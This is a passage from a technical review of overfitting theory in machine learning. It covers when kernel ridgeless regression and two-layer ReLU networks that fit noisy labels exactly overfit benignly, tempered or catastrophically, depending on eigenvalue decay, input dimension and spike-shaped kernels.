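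Even without label noise, the same assumption can lead to wrong predictions of how fast error falls with more data. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied the Laplace kernel on a line, with the sign of x as the label and few inputs near zero. When the density of inputs near zero is proportional to |x|, the test error of the ridgeless fit falls like 1/n, but the formula predicts n^(−4/3). With 1,000 times more data, the error would fall by a factor of 1,000, not the predicted 10,000.

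Almost all of this error comes from the gap between the two training inputs closest to zero on either side. Because the error depends on just two examples, it does not average out as n grows, although the formula's derivation assumes it does. Tomasini and colleagues found that in this setting the formula becomes accurate again if the ridge penalty is well above about n^(−1/2). For ridgeless regression, its predicted rate becomes correct only as d grows large, which helps explain why the formula works well on image data.

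Low dimension also caused trouble for a newer method. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) approximates a kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from simple statistics of the data. For normally distributed inputs, the approximation fails for the Laplace kernel, but not the Gaussian kernel, when the effective dimension (R₀ from the previous section) is low. The paper attributes this to the Laplace kernel's cusp at x = x′, where the Gaussian kernel is smooth.

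### What has been proved

Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, replaced the physics methods with a proof under weaker assumptions on the features. The features must be independent and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but they need not be Gaussian. There must be finitely many of them, at least a fixed multiple of n. With high probability, the excess risk then stays between two positive constants if the eigenvalues follow a power law, and is at least a constant times n if they decay exponentially. The theorem confirms that overfitting is tempered for power laws, but not that the excess risk is (α − 1)σ².

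The proof depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the table G. If it is very small, some combinations of label errors require very large weights to fit. As in linear regression, the patterns beyond the n-th act like a ridge penalty equal to the sum of their eigenvalues. For a power law this sum is about nλₙ/(α − 1), so the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least of order nλₙ. For exponential decay the sum is of order λₙ, which is n times smaller and too small to stop the last few patterns from fitting noise.

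When Cheng and colleagues then dropped the requirement of independence, their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of G gained a random factor that can shrink to zero as n grows. In simulations with sine or cosine features, the smallest eigenvalue did become far smaller than nλₙ. On a line, this happens because some inputs fall so close together that their rows of G are almost equal. Among 1,000 random inputs between 0 and 1, the closest two are typically about a millionth apart.

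A nearly singular kernel matrix G does not always lead to a large test error. With normally distributed one-dimensional inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of G for the Laplace kernel also shrank, but the test error remained bounded. The fitted function is very steep between neighbouring inputs with different labels, but few new inputs land in so small a gap.

Real eigenfunctions can also have far heavier tails than Gaussian variables. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2023) considers the Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs on a line. It proves that, for one choice of bandwidth, the average fourth power of the i-th eigenfunction grows at least as fast as e^(2i), compared with a value of 3 for a standard normal variable. Since the average square is 1, such an eigenfunction must be close to zero for most inputs and very large for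 a few.

For a broad class of real kernels with power-law eigenvalues, Barzilai and Shamir proved that the signal part of the excess risk goes to zero and the noise part is at most of order σ²n^(2(α−1)), up to logarithmic factors. They call this "nearly tempered". For the Laplace kernel the bound is σ²n^(2/d). At a million examples, n^(2/d) is a million for d = 2, about 16 for d = 10 and 1.3 for d = 100, so the guarantee is useful only in high dimension. Alexander Rakhlin and Xiyu Zhai had already proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) that the Laplace kernel's excess risk stays above a positive constant in every fixed odd dimension, for any bandwidth, even one chosen after seeing the data.

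Simulations suggest that the error from fitting noise can grow with the sample size n when the eigenvalues decay as a power law. Cheng and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from a disk in the plane and compared two kernels. The error of the Laplace kernel levelled off, while that of the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer kept growing with n. They conclude that the tempered prediction for power-law kernels may be too optimistic. Barzilai and Shamir saw similar growth on the disk for a related kernel of a three-layer network. They plotted the median of 100 trials because a few trials gave extreme values.

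These simulations do not contradict the prediction for ReLU networks on a sphere, where all inputs have the same length. The formula that Cheng and colleagues used for the tangent kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs. It has kinks only where that product is 1 or −1, which in the disk happens only for points on the rim. For all other inputs the kernel is smooth, like the Gaussian kernel, which may be why the error grew. The experiment still shows why eigenvalues alone may not be enough to classify a kernel.

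With a large enough ridge penalty, the same upper bounds on the error hold for real and independent features. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* for a penalty c of at least order nλₙ, which is about the size of the penalty that the weak patterns already supply under a power law. In their simulations, they replaced the sine waves of the kernel min(x, x′) with Gaussian numbers or random signs. With 2,000 features and up to 1,000 examples, the error fell at the same rate in all three versions.

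Below that penalty, the test error due to noise is proved to be of order σ² for independent features, while the general upper bound for actual kernels is still σ²n^(2(α−1)). Cheng and colleagues leave open how tight this bound is and which property of the eigenfunctions distinguishes the Laplace kernel from the tangent kernel on the disk.

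## When the number of examples and the dimension grow together

Eigenvalue decay determines whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic when the kernel and the input distribution stay the same as n grows. If the dimension d also grows, the eigenvalues change, and a kernel can overfit benignly even if it never does in a fixed dimension.

Researchers study both limits, with d fixed and with d growing alongside n. Cheng and colleagues object that theorems with infinite d may not fit real data sets, whose dimension is finite. Medvedev and colleagues answer that people with more data often use more input features too. Theory gave another reason to let d grow. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) recounts that kernel interpolation turned out to predict poorly in fixed dimension, so some researchers suspected that high-dimensional data might explain benign overfitting.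 Any real task has one n and one d, so either limit is useful only if it describes the error at those values.

### Blocks of patterns

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, as e^(x·x′) does. On a sphere, this includes the Gaussian kernel. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials in the coordinates, and all patterns of the same degree k have the same eigenvalue. They form a block of

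N(d, k) = (2k + d − 2)(k + d − 3)! / (k! (d − 2)!)

members, which is about d^k/k! when d is much larger than k. For d = 1,000 there are 1,000 linear patterns, 500,499 quadratic ones and 167,166,000 cubic ones.

Each block's share of the eigenvalue total hardly depends on d. The quadratic share is divided among 500 times as many patterns as the linear share, so each quadratic pattern has a far smaller eigenvalue. With 30,000 examples, the model learns the constant and the linear patterns. The quadratic and higher patterns act as a ridge penalty and absorb the noise, as the weak coordinates do in linear regression.

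The noise there added σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the test error, up to constants, where k* counts the strong directions and R_{k*} is the effective number of weak ones. Here k* is 1,001 and R_{k*} is at least about 500,000, so the noise adds about (0.03 + 0.06)σ² or less. At 500,000 examples, the second term alone can be close to 1. There are then about as many examples as quadratic patterns, so the model learns each of these patterns only in part and uses them to fit much of the noise. At 10 million examples, the model has learned the quadratic patterns and fits the noise with the cubic block, and the two terms are 0.05 and 0.06.

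The test-error formula for kernel regression gives values without unknown constants. For the kernel e^(x·x′) and d = 1,000 they are:

| Examples | Highest degree learned | Noise cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | linear, in part | 0.24σ² |
| 30,000 | linear | 0.06σ² |
| 500,000 | quadratic, in part | 0.38σ² |
| 10,000,000 | quadratic | 0.09σ² |

Increasing the number of examples from 30,000 to 500,000 makes the harm from noise six times larger. For this kernel, the harm peaks at 0.41σ², at about 720,000 examples. The peak is finite, unlike the one at d = n in linear regression, because the cubic and higher patterns still act as a ridge penalty. A kernel with less weight on those patterns has a higher peak, closer to 500,000 examples.

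Between the peaks, the fitted function again resembles the spiky model of the ten-example data set. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the sum of a smooth part, which is the best polynomial approximation of the degree that the data can support, and a spiky part, which fits the noise.

Neighbouring blocks differ in size by a factor of about d/(k + 1), so at the best n between them the two terms of the noise cost add up to about 2√((k + 1)/d). This minimum falls as d grows and rises with the degree k. Once k is comparable to d, each block is only a constant factor larger than the last, so no n falls clearly between two blocks, and the fixed-dimension limit begins. For d = 10, the blocks of degree 10 and 11 have 68,068 and 119,340 members, so a data set of ordinary size is already in this regime. For d = 1,000, the block of degree 1,000 has about 10^600 members,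 far more than the number of examples in any data set.

### Repeated descents

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, derived a bound with this shape for inputs with independent coordinates. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), the noise cost is at most a constant times

σ² (d^k/n + n/d^(k+1)).

The bound is smallest at n = d^(k+1/2), where it falls like n^(−1/3) for k = 1 and like n^(−1/5) for k = 2. This best rate gets slower as d grows more slowly with n. An upper bound is not enough to prove that the peaks exist, and Liang and colleagues left that open. But when they simulated the error from noise with n fixed at 5,000 and d varied, it had several peaks, at the values of d that their theory predicts.

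In 2024, Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for inner-product kernels on the sphere. If n grows like d^γ and l is the integer part of γ, the noise cost is of order

σ² (d^(l−γ) + d^(γ−l−1)).

When γ is a whole number, one of the terms stays constant as n and d grow, so the overfitting cannot be benign. For any other γ, the error from fitting the noise goes to zero. The 2024 review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* places the peaks more precisely at n ≈ d^γ/γ!, which is 500,000 for d = 1,000 and γ = 2.

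Even when the error from noise vanishes, overfitting may not be benign, because the kernel also does not learn any part of the true function with degree above l. Zhang, Lu and Lin assume that the squared size of the function's degree-k part is at most of order d^(−ks), for some s ≥ 0. If s = 0, a fixed share of the function can remain unlearned, and the excess risk does not vanish. If s > 0, overfitting is benign for every γ that is not a whole number.

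This is a strong assumption about the task. For s = 1 and d = 1,000, the quadratic part of the true function can account for only about a millionth of its squared size. The function has to become simpler as d grows. In the fixed-dimension limit, by contrast, the task stays the same and the whole function can eventually be learned from the data.

The phase diagram shows when the minimum-norm interpolator reaches the best possible rate. When n grows like d^1.5, it reaches that rate if the target function's smoothness s is at most 0.5. For smoother functions, other methods do better, because the interpolator's error from noise stays at order d^(−1/2) however smooth the function is. When n grows like d^2.5, the threshold for s is 0.25.

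### Tuning the Gaussian kernel

In a fixed dimension, the Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth overfits catastrophically, but practitioners usually shrink the bandwidth as they collect more data. Medvedev and colleagues asked whether this helps when n inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Neighbouring inputs are typically n^(−1/(d−1)) apart, up to a constant, and the outcome depends on how the bandwidth compares with this spacing.

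| Bandwidth | Limit of the test error | Compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than the spacing | Finite | No better |
| Proportional to the spacing | Finite, above the Bayes risk | Worse unless the label noise is small |
| Much larger than the spacing | Infinite | Worse |

If the bandwidth is too small, the prediction at a typical new input is close to zero, because no training example is near enough to affect it. If the bandwidth is proportional to the spacing between training examples, each prediction depends mainly on a limited number of neighbours, and that number does not grow with more data. Tuning the bandwidth can therefore make catastrophic overfitting tempered, but never benign. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether a bandwidth proportional to the spacing can give a lower test error than always predicting zero when there is little noise.

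These results rely on the test-error formula, which is not exact in low dimension, but the main negative conclusion has separate support. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proved, for fixed training inputs, that ridgeless regression with a large class of kernels does not converge to the true function for any bandwidth, even one chosen after seeing the data. These kernels depend only on the difference between two inputs, as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels do.

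The formula is on firmer ground when d grows, since Theodor Misiakiewicz and Basil Saeed proved that its error vanishes if d grows fast enough with n. From it, Medvedev and colleagues derived a bound for any n and d. If L patterns lie in the blocks that are complete before the n-th pattern, and U patterns lie in those blocks and the next one together, then

noise cost ≤ σ² (1/((1 − L/n)(1 − n/U)) − 1).

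For d = 1,000 and n = 30,000, L is 1,001 and U is 501,500, so the bound is 0.10σ², compared with 0.06σ² in the table for e^(x·x′).

They used this kind of bound to study how slowly d can grow with n while overfitting stays benign. If d = log₂ n, no inner-product kernel in a broad class overfits benignly on the sphere, because the degree that the data can support grows in proportion to d, so neighbouring blocks always have comparable sizes. If d = 2^√(log₂ n), the Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth does overfit benignly, because the supported degree grows only about as fast as log₂ d, so the gaps between blocks keep widening.

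At the second rate, d grows more slowly than any positive power of n, reaching 16 at 65,536 examples and 256 at about 1.8 × 10^19. The bound on the extra test error from fitting noise also falls slowly, roughly like σ²/log n. But the true function may be a polynomial whose degree grows with d, or not a polynomial at all. When n grows like a fixed power of d, the corresponding result covers only polynomials up to a fixed degree.

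### How many dimensions an image has

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image are far from independent. If the images were instead spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of training images, 50,000, would be well above the 3,072 linear patterns and well below the 4.7 million quadratic ones. Fitting the noise would then add about (0.06 + 0.01)σ² to the test error.

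One correction uses the intrinsic dimension of the data. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) uses two measures of intrinsic dimension. The Minkowski dimension depends on how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the data rises as the balls shrink. The effective dimension depends on the kernel.

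When the number of examples grows and the dimension stays fixed, the intrinsic dimension is the one that matters, because it determines how quickly neighbouring examples get closer together. For example, the weighted average that Barzilai and colleagues simulated did best when its exponent matched the dimension of the surface. Likewise, adding coordinates that only repeat existing ones would not make the Laplace kernel's overfitting milder.

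Even data that fill all d dimensions can vary mostly along a few of them. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, consider normally distributed inputs whose j-th variance is proportional to j^(−α). They measure the effective dimension with the ranks r₀ and R₀ from linear regression. For d = 3,072 these are:

| α | r₀ | R₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
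| 0.5 | 109 | 1,390 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Unequal variances can also remove the gaps between blocks of eigenvalues. For large d, this happens once α exceeds 1/2, when a quadratic pattern in the strongest coordinate can have a larger eigenvalue than a linear pattern in the weakest one. Wortsman and Loureiro proved for a particular family of kernels with α below 1 that the number of examples needed scales with the effective dimension rather than d.

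*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, August 2026) works out the noise cost for such inputs and polynomial kernels. For α below 1, the noise cost still peaks when n is proportional to a whole power of d, but as α approaches 1 the peaks shrink towards zero and the valleys between them become shallower. For α above 1, the effective dimension stays finite as d goes to infinity, and the noise cost of the ridgeless fit levels off at a constant, so the overfitting is tempered. The kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^(−α) in this case, up to logarithmic factors, and the formula for power laws would put the constant at (α − 1)σ². Noise therefore does least harm when α is near 1, which is also the borderline for benign overfitting in linear regression with fixed variances.

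Unequal variances can also make the true function easier to learn. If that function depends mostly on the high-variance directions, the model begins to learn its degree-m part at about d^(m(1−α)) examples, instead of the d^m needed when the variances are equal. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.25, the model starts to learn the quadratic part at about 32,000 examples instead of a million.

In the study of overfitting, "high-dimensional" should therefore describe the kernel's eigenvalues at the actual sample size, not the number of coordinates. Data are high-dimensional in this sense if the patterns too weak to learn far outnumber the examples and few patterns are partly learned. Rizzi and colleagues cite work that found approximate power-law correlations between tokens in text and power-law variances in images. Because of the image result, the equal-variance calculation for CIFAR-10 is probably too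 optimistic.

There is less direct evidence on overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues varied the dimension of a sphere in their Gaussian kernel experiments, not the intrinsic dimension of images, and they describe the effect of dimension as an open question. Their image networks had a clean error close to the share of wrong labels, far above the small error that noise would add for a kernel if the data varied equally in 3,072 directions. But the networks were trained to classify and the kernels to minimize squared error, so this comparison cannot show the effective dimension of the photographs.

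## Why smooth interpolators fail in fixed dimension, and how spikes avoid it

The test-error formula for kernel regression predicts that the harm from fitting noise does not vanish when the dimension d is fixed, but its derivation treats the eigenfunctions' values as independent Gaussian variables. A geometric argument that doesn't need this assumption shows that overfitting in fixed dimension cannot be benign for any exact fit that is about as smooth as the data allow, whether or not a kernel produced it.

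### Measuring smoothness

A Sobolev norm measures a function by the size of its derivatives. For a whole number m and a power q ≥ 1, it is the sum of the terms

(∫ |Df|^q dx)^(1/q),

where Df runs over the function itself and all its derivatives up to order m. Functions that change slowly have a small norm, and steep or sharply bent ones have a large norm. For q = 2, the norm belongs to a kernel, and m can also be a fraction. The Laplace kernel has m = (d + 1)/2, so with three-dimensional inputs its norm counts first and second derivatives.

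A bump of height 1 and radius r could fit one wrong label. Its m-th derivatives have a size of about 1/r^m on a volume of about r^d, so for small r the q-th power of its norm is about r^(d − mq). If mq is below d, thinner bumps have a smaller norm, so keeping the norm small does not prevent spikes. The results below assume that mq is above d, in which case thinner bumps have a larger norm. For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, the squared norm is about 1/r, so halving the radius doubles it.

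### Why each wrong label spoils a volume of about 1/n

Suppose n inputs are spread at random over a cube with sides of length 1 in d = 3 dimensions, and we use the Laplace norm. The distance from an input to its nearest neighbour is of order n^(−1/3), and it averages 0.055 when n = 1,000.

One way to fit every label is to place a separate bump of radius about n^(−1/3) at each example. Each bump adds about n^(1/3) to the squared norm, so all n bumps add about n^(4/3). The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is therefore at most of order n^(4/3), or n^(1/3) per example on average.

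At an example with a wrong label, the fitted function must equal that label. By a Sobolev inequality, it can return to the truth within a distance r only if its squared norm near that point is at least about 1/r. If that squared norm is at most about n^(1/3), r must be at least of order n^(−1/3). The function therefore stays close to the wrong label throughout a ball of volume about 1/n.

A few examples could account for far more than the average share of the norm and have much thinner bumps, but most cannot. A constant fraction of the n examples are both noisy and well separated from their neighbours, so the spoiled balls fill a constant fraction of the cube.

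### From the Laplace kernel to all smooth interpolators

Rakhlin and Zhai gave the first proof of this kind, for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. They used odd dimensions because m = (d + 1)/2 is then a whole number and the norm has an explicit form. The main difficulty was that a user might choose the bandwidth after seeing the data.

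If the bandwidth is at least comparable to the spacing between examples, the argument above applies. If it is much smaller, the fit consists of narrow peaks that fall to zero between examples. Rakhlin and Zhai showed that the fit's average square is then at most two thirds of the true function's, at least for evenly spread inputs. The error is therefore at least (1 − √(2/3))², or about 3%, of the true function's average square. These two cases cover every bandwidth.

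Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to kernels with d/2 < m < 3d/4 in any fixed dimension. This range includes the Laplace kernel when d > 2. He bounded the norm through the eigenvalues of the table G of similarities between training inputs, instead of building bumps.

The proof does not reach smoother kernels because some pairs of examples are very close together. Among n random inputs, the closest two are typically about n^(−2/d) apart, and their labels have different noise. Fitting both adds about n^((4m − 2d)/d) to the squared norm, compared with n^(2m/d) for all the typical examples together. When m is greater than d, the closest pair adds more than the typical examples do (n⁶ compared with n⁴ for d = 3 and m = 6), so a bound on the total norm hardly restricts the function near a typical example. Buchholz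 thought the limit on m could probably rise from 3d/4 to d, and conjectured that smoother kernels fail as well.

Haas and colleagues, in *Mind the spikes*, showed that the harm does not depend on an exact fit. Their first theorem covers every function that meets two conditions, for the same range of m:

- its training error is below σ² by at least a fixed fraction, so it has fitted some of the noise
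- its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's.

With high probability, the excess risk of every such function is at least a constant times σ². The theorem therefore also covers ridge regression with a small penalty and gradient descent that stops late. The proof uses the fact that a fixed share of the total noise cannot be concentrated in just a few examples, so the function must be wrong at a constant share of all the examples.

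A separate theorem by Haas and colleagues has no upper limit on m. It covers kernels on a whole sphere that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, including the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks. With these kernels, the average excess risk stays above a constant times σ² for ridgeless regression and for any ridge penalty up to order nλₙ, where λₙ is the n-th eigenvalue. The theorem confirms, without assuming Gaussian features, that infinitely wide ReLU networks do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension.

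For powers q other than 2, there is no kernel, and the smallest-norm fit is no longer a weighted sum of the labels. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues treated this case in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. Let f be any function that fits all the labels exactly and whose norm is at most γ times the minimum. If

d/q < m < 1.5d/q,

then for large enough n, with high probability,

excess risk of f ≥ C γ^(−qd/(mq − d)).

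The constant C depends on m, d, q, the loss and the data distribution, but not on n. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a density between two positive limits on a bounded region, that the labels are noisy everywhere, and that the best predictor has a finite norm. The theorem allows any loss that is zero only when the prediction equals the label and does not grow too fast, which includes squared and absolute error. Karhadkar and colleagues leave classification losses to future work.

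Allowing powers q other than 2 extends the theorem to dimensions 1 and 2. With q = 2, no whole number m lies in the permitted range in those dimensions, but with m = 1, the theorem applies in every dimension d if q is between d and 1.5d.

The upper end of the range also has to do with close pairs. The norm that each example's bump needs depends on the random distance to the example's nearest neighbour. The q-th power of this norm has a finite mean if mq < 2d, but a finite variance only if mq < 1.5d.

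These theorems don't distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting, because the error stays above a constant in both cases. In the disk simulations, for example, the error of the ReLU tangent kernel kept growing with n. The proofs also don't show how the constant depends on d, so they can't be used to check the σ²/d that the eigenvalue formula predicts for the Laplace kernel.

### A kernel with a built-in spike

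In the Laplace example with d = 3, the exponent of γ in the lower bound is −6, so allowing a norm √10 times the minimum makes the bound 1,000 times smaller. Bumps follow the same scaling, since those with a tenth of the radius have ten times the squared norm and fill a thousandth of the volume. An interpolator can therefore avoid the lower bound if its norm grows faster than the minimum norm as n increases.

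Haas and colleagues achieved this by changing the kernel. They added a very narrow second kernel to an ordinary one:

K(x, x′) + c·S((x − x′)/w),

where S equals 1 at zero and falls off quickly, w is a tiny bandwidth and c is the height of the spike. Two different training inputs are too far apart for the narrow term to matter, so it only adds c to each diagonal entry of the table of similarities. The table becomes G + cI, and the weights (G + cI)⁻¹y are exactly those of ridge regression with penalty c. At a typical new input, the narrow term is zero and the prediction is the ridge prediction. At a training input, it adds the residual that ridge regression leaves.

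For example, suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, their labels are 1 and 0, and the kernel is Laplace with bandwidth 1. With c = 1, the weights are 0.52 and −0.10. At the input 0, the smooth part predicts 0.48 and the spike adds 0.52, so the prediction equals the label, 1. At 0.5 the prediction is 0.26, all of it from the smooth part.

The weak coordinates in linear regression and the infinite weight at distance zero in singular-kernel averages play the same role as the spike. With a narrow enough spike, the model fits every label, and the noise adds little to its test error, as in ridge regression.

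Even the spikes at the two closest examples must not overlap, so w has to shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/d). For 1,000 examples in a unit square, the theorem of Haas and colleagues requires a bandwidth below about 0.00006, although the average distance from an example to its nearest neighbour is 0.016. Under this condition, and with c tuned like a ridge penalty, the minimum-norm fit overfits benignly in any fixed dimension. For true functions in a Sobolev space, its excess risk can fall as fast as that of the best-tuned ridge regression, up to a factor of log² n.

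The kernel has to change with n, because if w stays fixed, the distance between examples eventually falls below w, the spikes overlap, and the lower bounds apply again. According to Haas and colleagues, *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* independently proposed a special case of the construction, and *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) later used it to design kernels for quantum computers.

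*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows that benign overfitting requires some form of spike in regression with bounded labels. If overfitting is benign, the typical difference between the fitted function and the truth tends to σ at the training inputs. At new inputs, the chance that the difference exceeds any fixed size goes to zero.

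Spikes remain visible in stricter measures of error. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that, for bounded kernels, the minimum-norm interpolator never converges in certain norms slightly stronger than average squared error.

### A ripple in the activation function

Haas and colleagues also turned the spike into a change in the activation function, because a wide network's tangent kernel depends on that function. For a Gaussian spike, the extra term is close to a fast sine wave, and in their main experiment the activation function was

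max(0, x) + 0.01 (sin 100x + cos 100x).

The ripple is never larger than 0.015, but its slope reaches 1.4, while the slope of the ReLU function is 0 or 1. The tangent kernel depends on slopes, so a barely visible ripple can change it substantially. After training, the waves of the hidden units add up at the training inputs and mostly cancel elsewhere.

One experiment trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 points on a circle. Each label was the first coordinate plus noise of variance 0.25, and training ran for 2,500 epochs with one example per step. Both the ordinary ReLU network and the network with the ripple reached zero training error. The ReLU network fitted the labels too smoothly, and its test error rose during training. The test error of the network with the ripple fell throughout and ended close to the best possible value.

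Over 100 repetitions, each with new data and initial weights, the ReLU networks were right on average but varied a lot from run to run. The rippled networks were slightly biased towards zero and varied much less. Perfectly timed early stopping would have made the ReLU networks about as good.

When Haas and colleagues removed the ripple from the trained network's activation function but kept the learned weights, the remaining ReLU network followed the true function and no longer fitted the noise. Liu and Lu got a similar result on modular addition by discarding the weaker frequencies.

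Another experiment, with kernels, used 1,000 examples on a sphere in three-dimensional space. Narrower spikes lowered the error until the improvement levelled off, and the height c had a large effect. A Gaussian kernel with a Gaussian spike overfitted catastrophically when the spike was too wide, but beat the Laplace version when the spike was thin and c was well tuned.

The experiment with fifteen points on a circle shows that the mechanism works in a trained network, but it gives little evidence about large data sets. The width of 20,000 was meant to keep the network close to its kernel limit. Haas and colleagues consider it unclear how to design such activation functions for more complex architectures and data.

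### Are ordinary trained networks spiky?

Park and colleagues kept the standard ReLU activation and put the spikes into the initial weights instead. Most hidden units start active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, centred on a random point chosen independently of the data. The rest, a vanishing fraction, have ordinary Gaussian weights and learn the smooth part. For inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere of fixed dimension, Park and colleagues proved that continuous-time gradient descent reaches an exact fit whose excess risk goes to zero.

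Park and colleagues illustrated the kernel limit of this method on a sphere in three-dimensional space, with noise of variance 1/16. The mean excess risk fell from 0.143σ² at 250 examples to 0.0055σ² at 4,000. At 250 examples the caps had a radius of 0.00025, about 450 times smaller than the typical distance between neighbours. The guarantee for finite networks is far from practical, because in three dimensions the proof requires a width that grows roughly like n^10, or about 10^24 units for 250 examples, and a training time that grows roughly like n³. Park and colleagues did not determine the best possible bounds, so smaller networks may also work.

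Ordinary initial weights do not have this structure. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* cites a result that the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network interpolates one-dimensional data almost linearly, without spikes.

ReLU networks can represent spikes, so expressiveness is not the limitation. Mücke and Steinwart showed in 2019 that some networks with zero training error overfit benignly and others harmfully, but their result does not cover gradient descent.

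The most direct evidence about networks in practical use comes from the image experiments of Mallinar and colleagues, where the clean error was far too high for the networks to be spiky. The small transformers that Du and colleagues trained on addition came closer to spiky behaviour, at least when no more than 10% of the training answers were wrong.

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) found that networks, like the k-nearest-neighbour vote, withstand wrong labels scattered among correct ones but do badly when the wrong labels are concentrated in one region. This result is harder to interpret. A spiky interpolator would behave the same way because its smooth part also averages over neighbours, but so would a network that has not fitted the noise.

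The theorems about wide networks do not cover feature learning, and Park and colleagues leave open whether training can create localised features from initial weights that don't depend on n.

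## Two-layer ReLU networks: from tempered to benign as dimension grows

For one very simple task, researchers have proved theorems about networks whose features change during training. The true label is always +1, and each training label flips to −1 with probability p. Mallinar and colleagues saw tempered overfitting on this task in ten dimensions. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) proved in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* that two-layer ReLU classifiers overfit in a tempered way when inputs have one dimension. They also proved that the overfitting is benign when the input dimension d is far above n², under some assumptions about where training ends.

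The best predictor for this task answers + everywhere, so the clean error is the share of new inputs to which the network answers −. A network with k hidden units computes

f(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),  summed over the units j = 1 to k,

and answers + if f(x) is positive. Each unit has a weight vector wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. The theorems concern networks that classify every training example as labelled, including the roughly pn wrong ones.

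### What training converges to

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), where y is the recorded label. This loss never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example as labelled, scaling up the weights reduces the loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their direction can converge. Doubling all the weights and biases multiplies f(x) by four everywhere, so it changes no prediction.

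The examples with the smallest y f(x) dominate the loss. An example with y f(x) = 5 contributes 0.0067, and one with y f(x) = 10 contributes 0.00005. Gradient descent therefore mostly increases the smallest value of y f(x), which is called the margin. In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, showed where this leads when the steps are very small. The direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the problem

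minimise |θ|² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ lists all weights and biases. The global solution is the maximum-margin network. It reaches a margin of 1 with the smallest weights, which is the same as reaching the largest margin with weights of a given size.

A stationary point, or KKT point, meets the first-order conditions for a minimum:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ),  with every λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1.

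The weights are thus a combination of contributions from the examples exactly on the margin. In a linear model, every stationary point is a global minimum (*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, 2025), but this fails for ReLU networks. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, whose labels alternate. With only the weights counted in the norm, not the biases, the smallest possible value of half the squared norm is 6, but there are also stationary points with values of 7 and 11.

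The convergence theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. Kornowski and colleagues prove weaker results for all stationary points and sharper ones for networks that end at a local minimum or close to the global minimum.

### One dimension: a wrong label spoils half of each gap

Let the inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The function f then consists of straight pieces, and each unit bends it at −bⱼ/wⱼ. The slope changes there by |vⱼwⱼ|, and the unit adds at least 2|vⱼwⱼ| to the squared norm, so f bends little when the weights are small.

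Kornowski and colleagues proved that, once n is large enough, the expected clean error at any local minimum of the margin problem lies between p/8 and 2p. If 10% of the labels are wrong (p = 0.1), the error is between 1.25% and 20%. These bounds hold for any width at which the network can fit the data.

For the lower bound, take an isolated wrong label, a − example with a + example on either side. At a local minimum, f is −1 at the wrong label, +1 at the next example to its right, and straight in between, so it is negative on half of that gap. If f overshot either value or bent in the gap, a slight adjustment of two units would lower the norm and still fit every label. A random input falls in such a gap with probability p(1 − p)², which is at least p/4, so it falls in the negative half with probability at least p/8.

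For the upper bound, a similar argument shows that f is never negative between two neighbouring + examples. A new input has at least one − neighbour with probability at most 2p.

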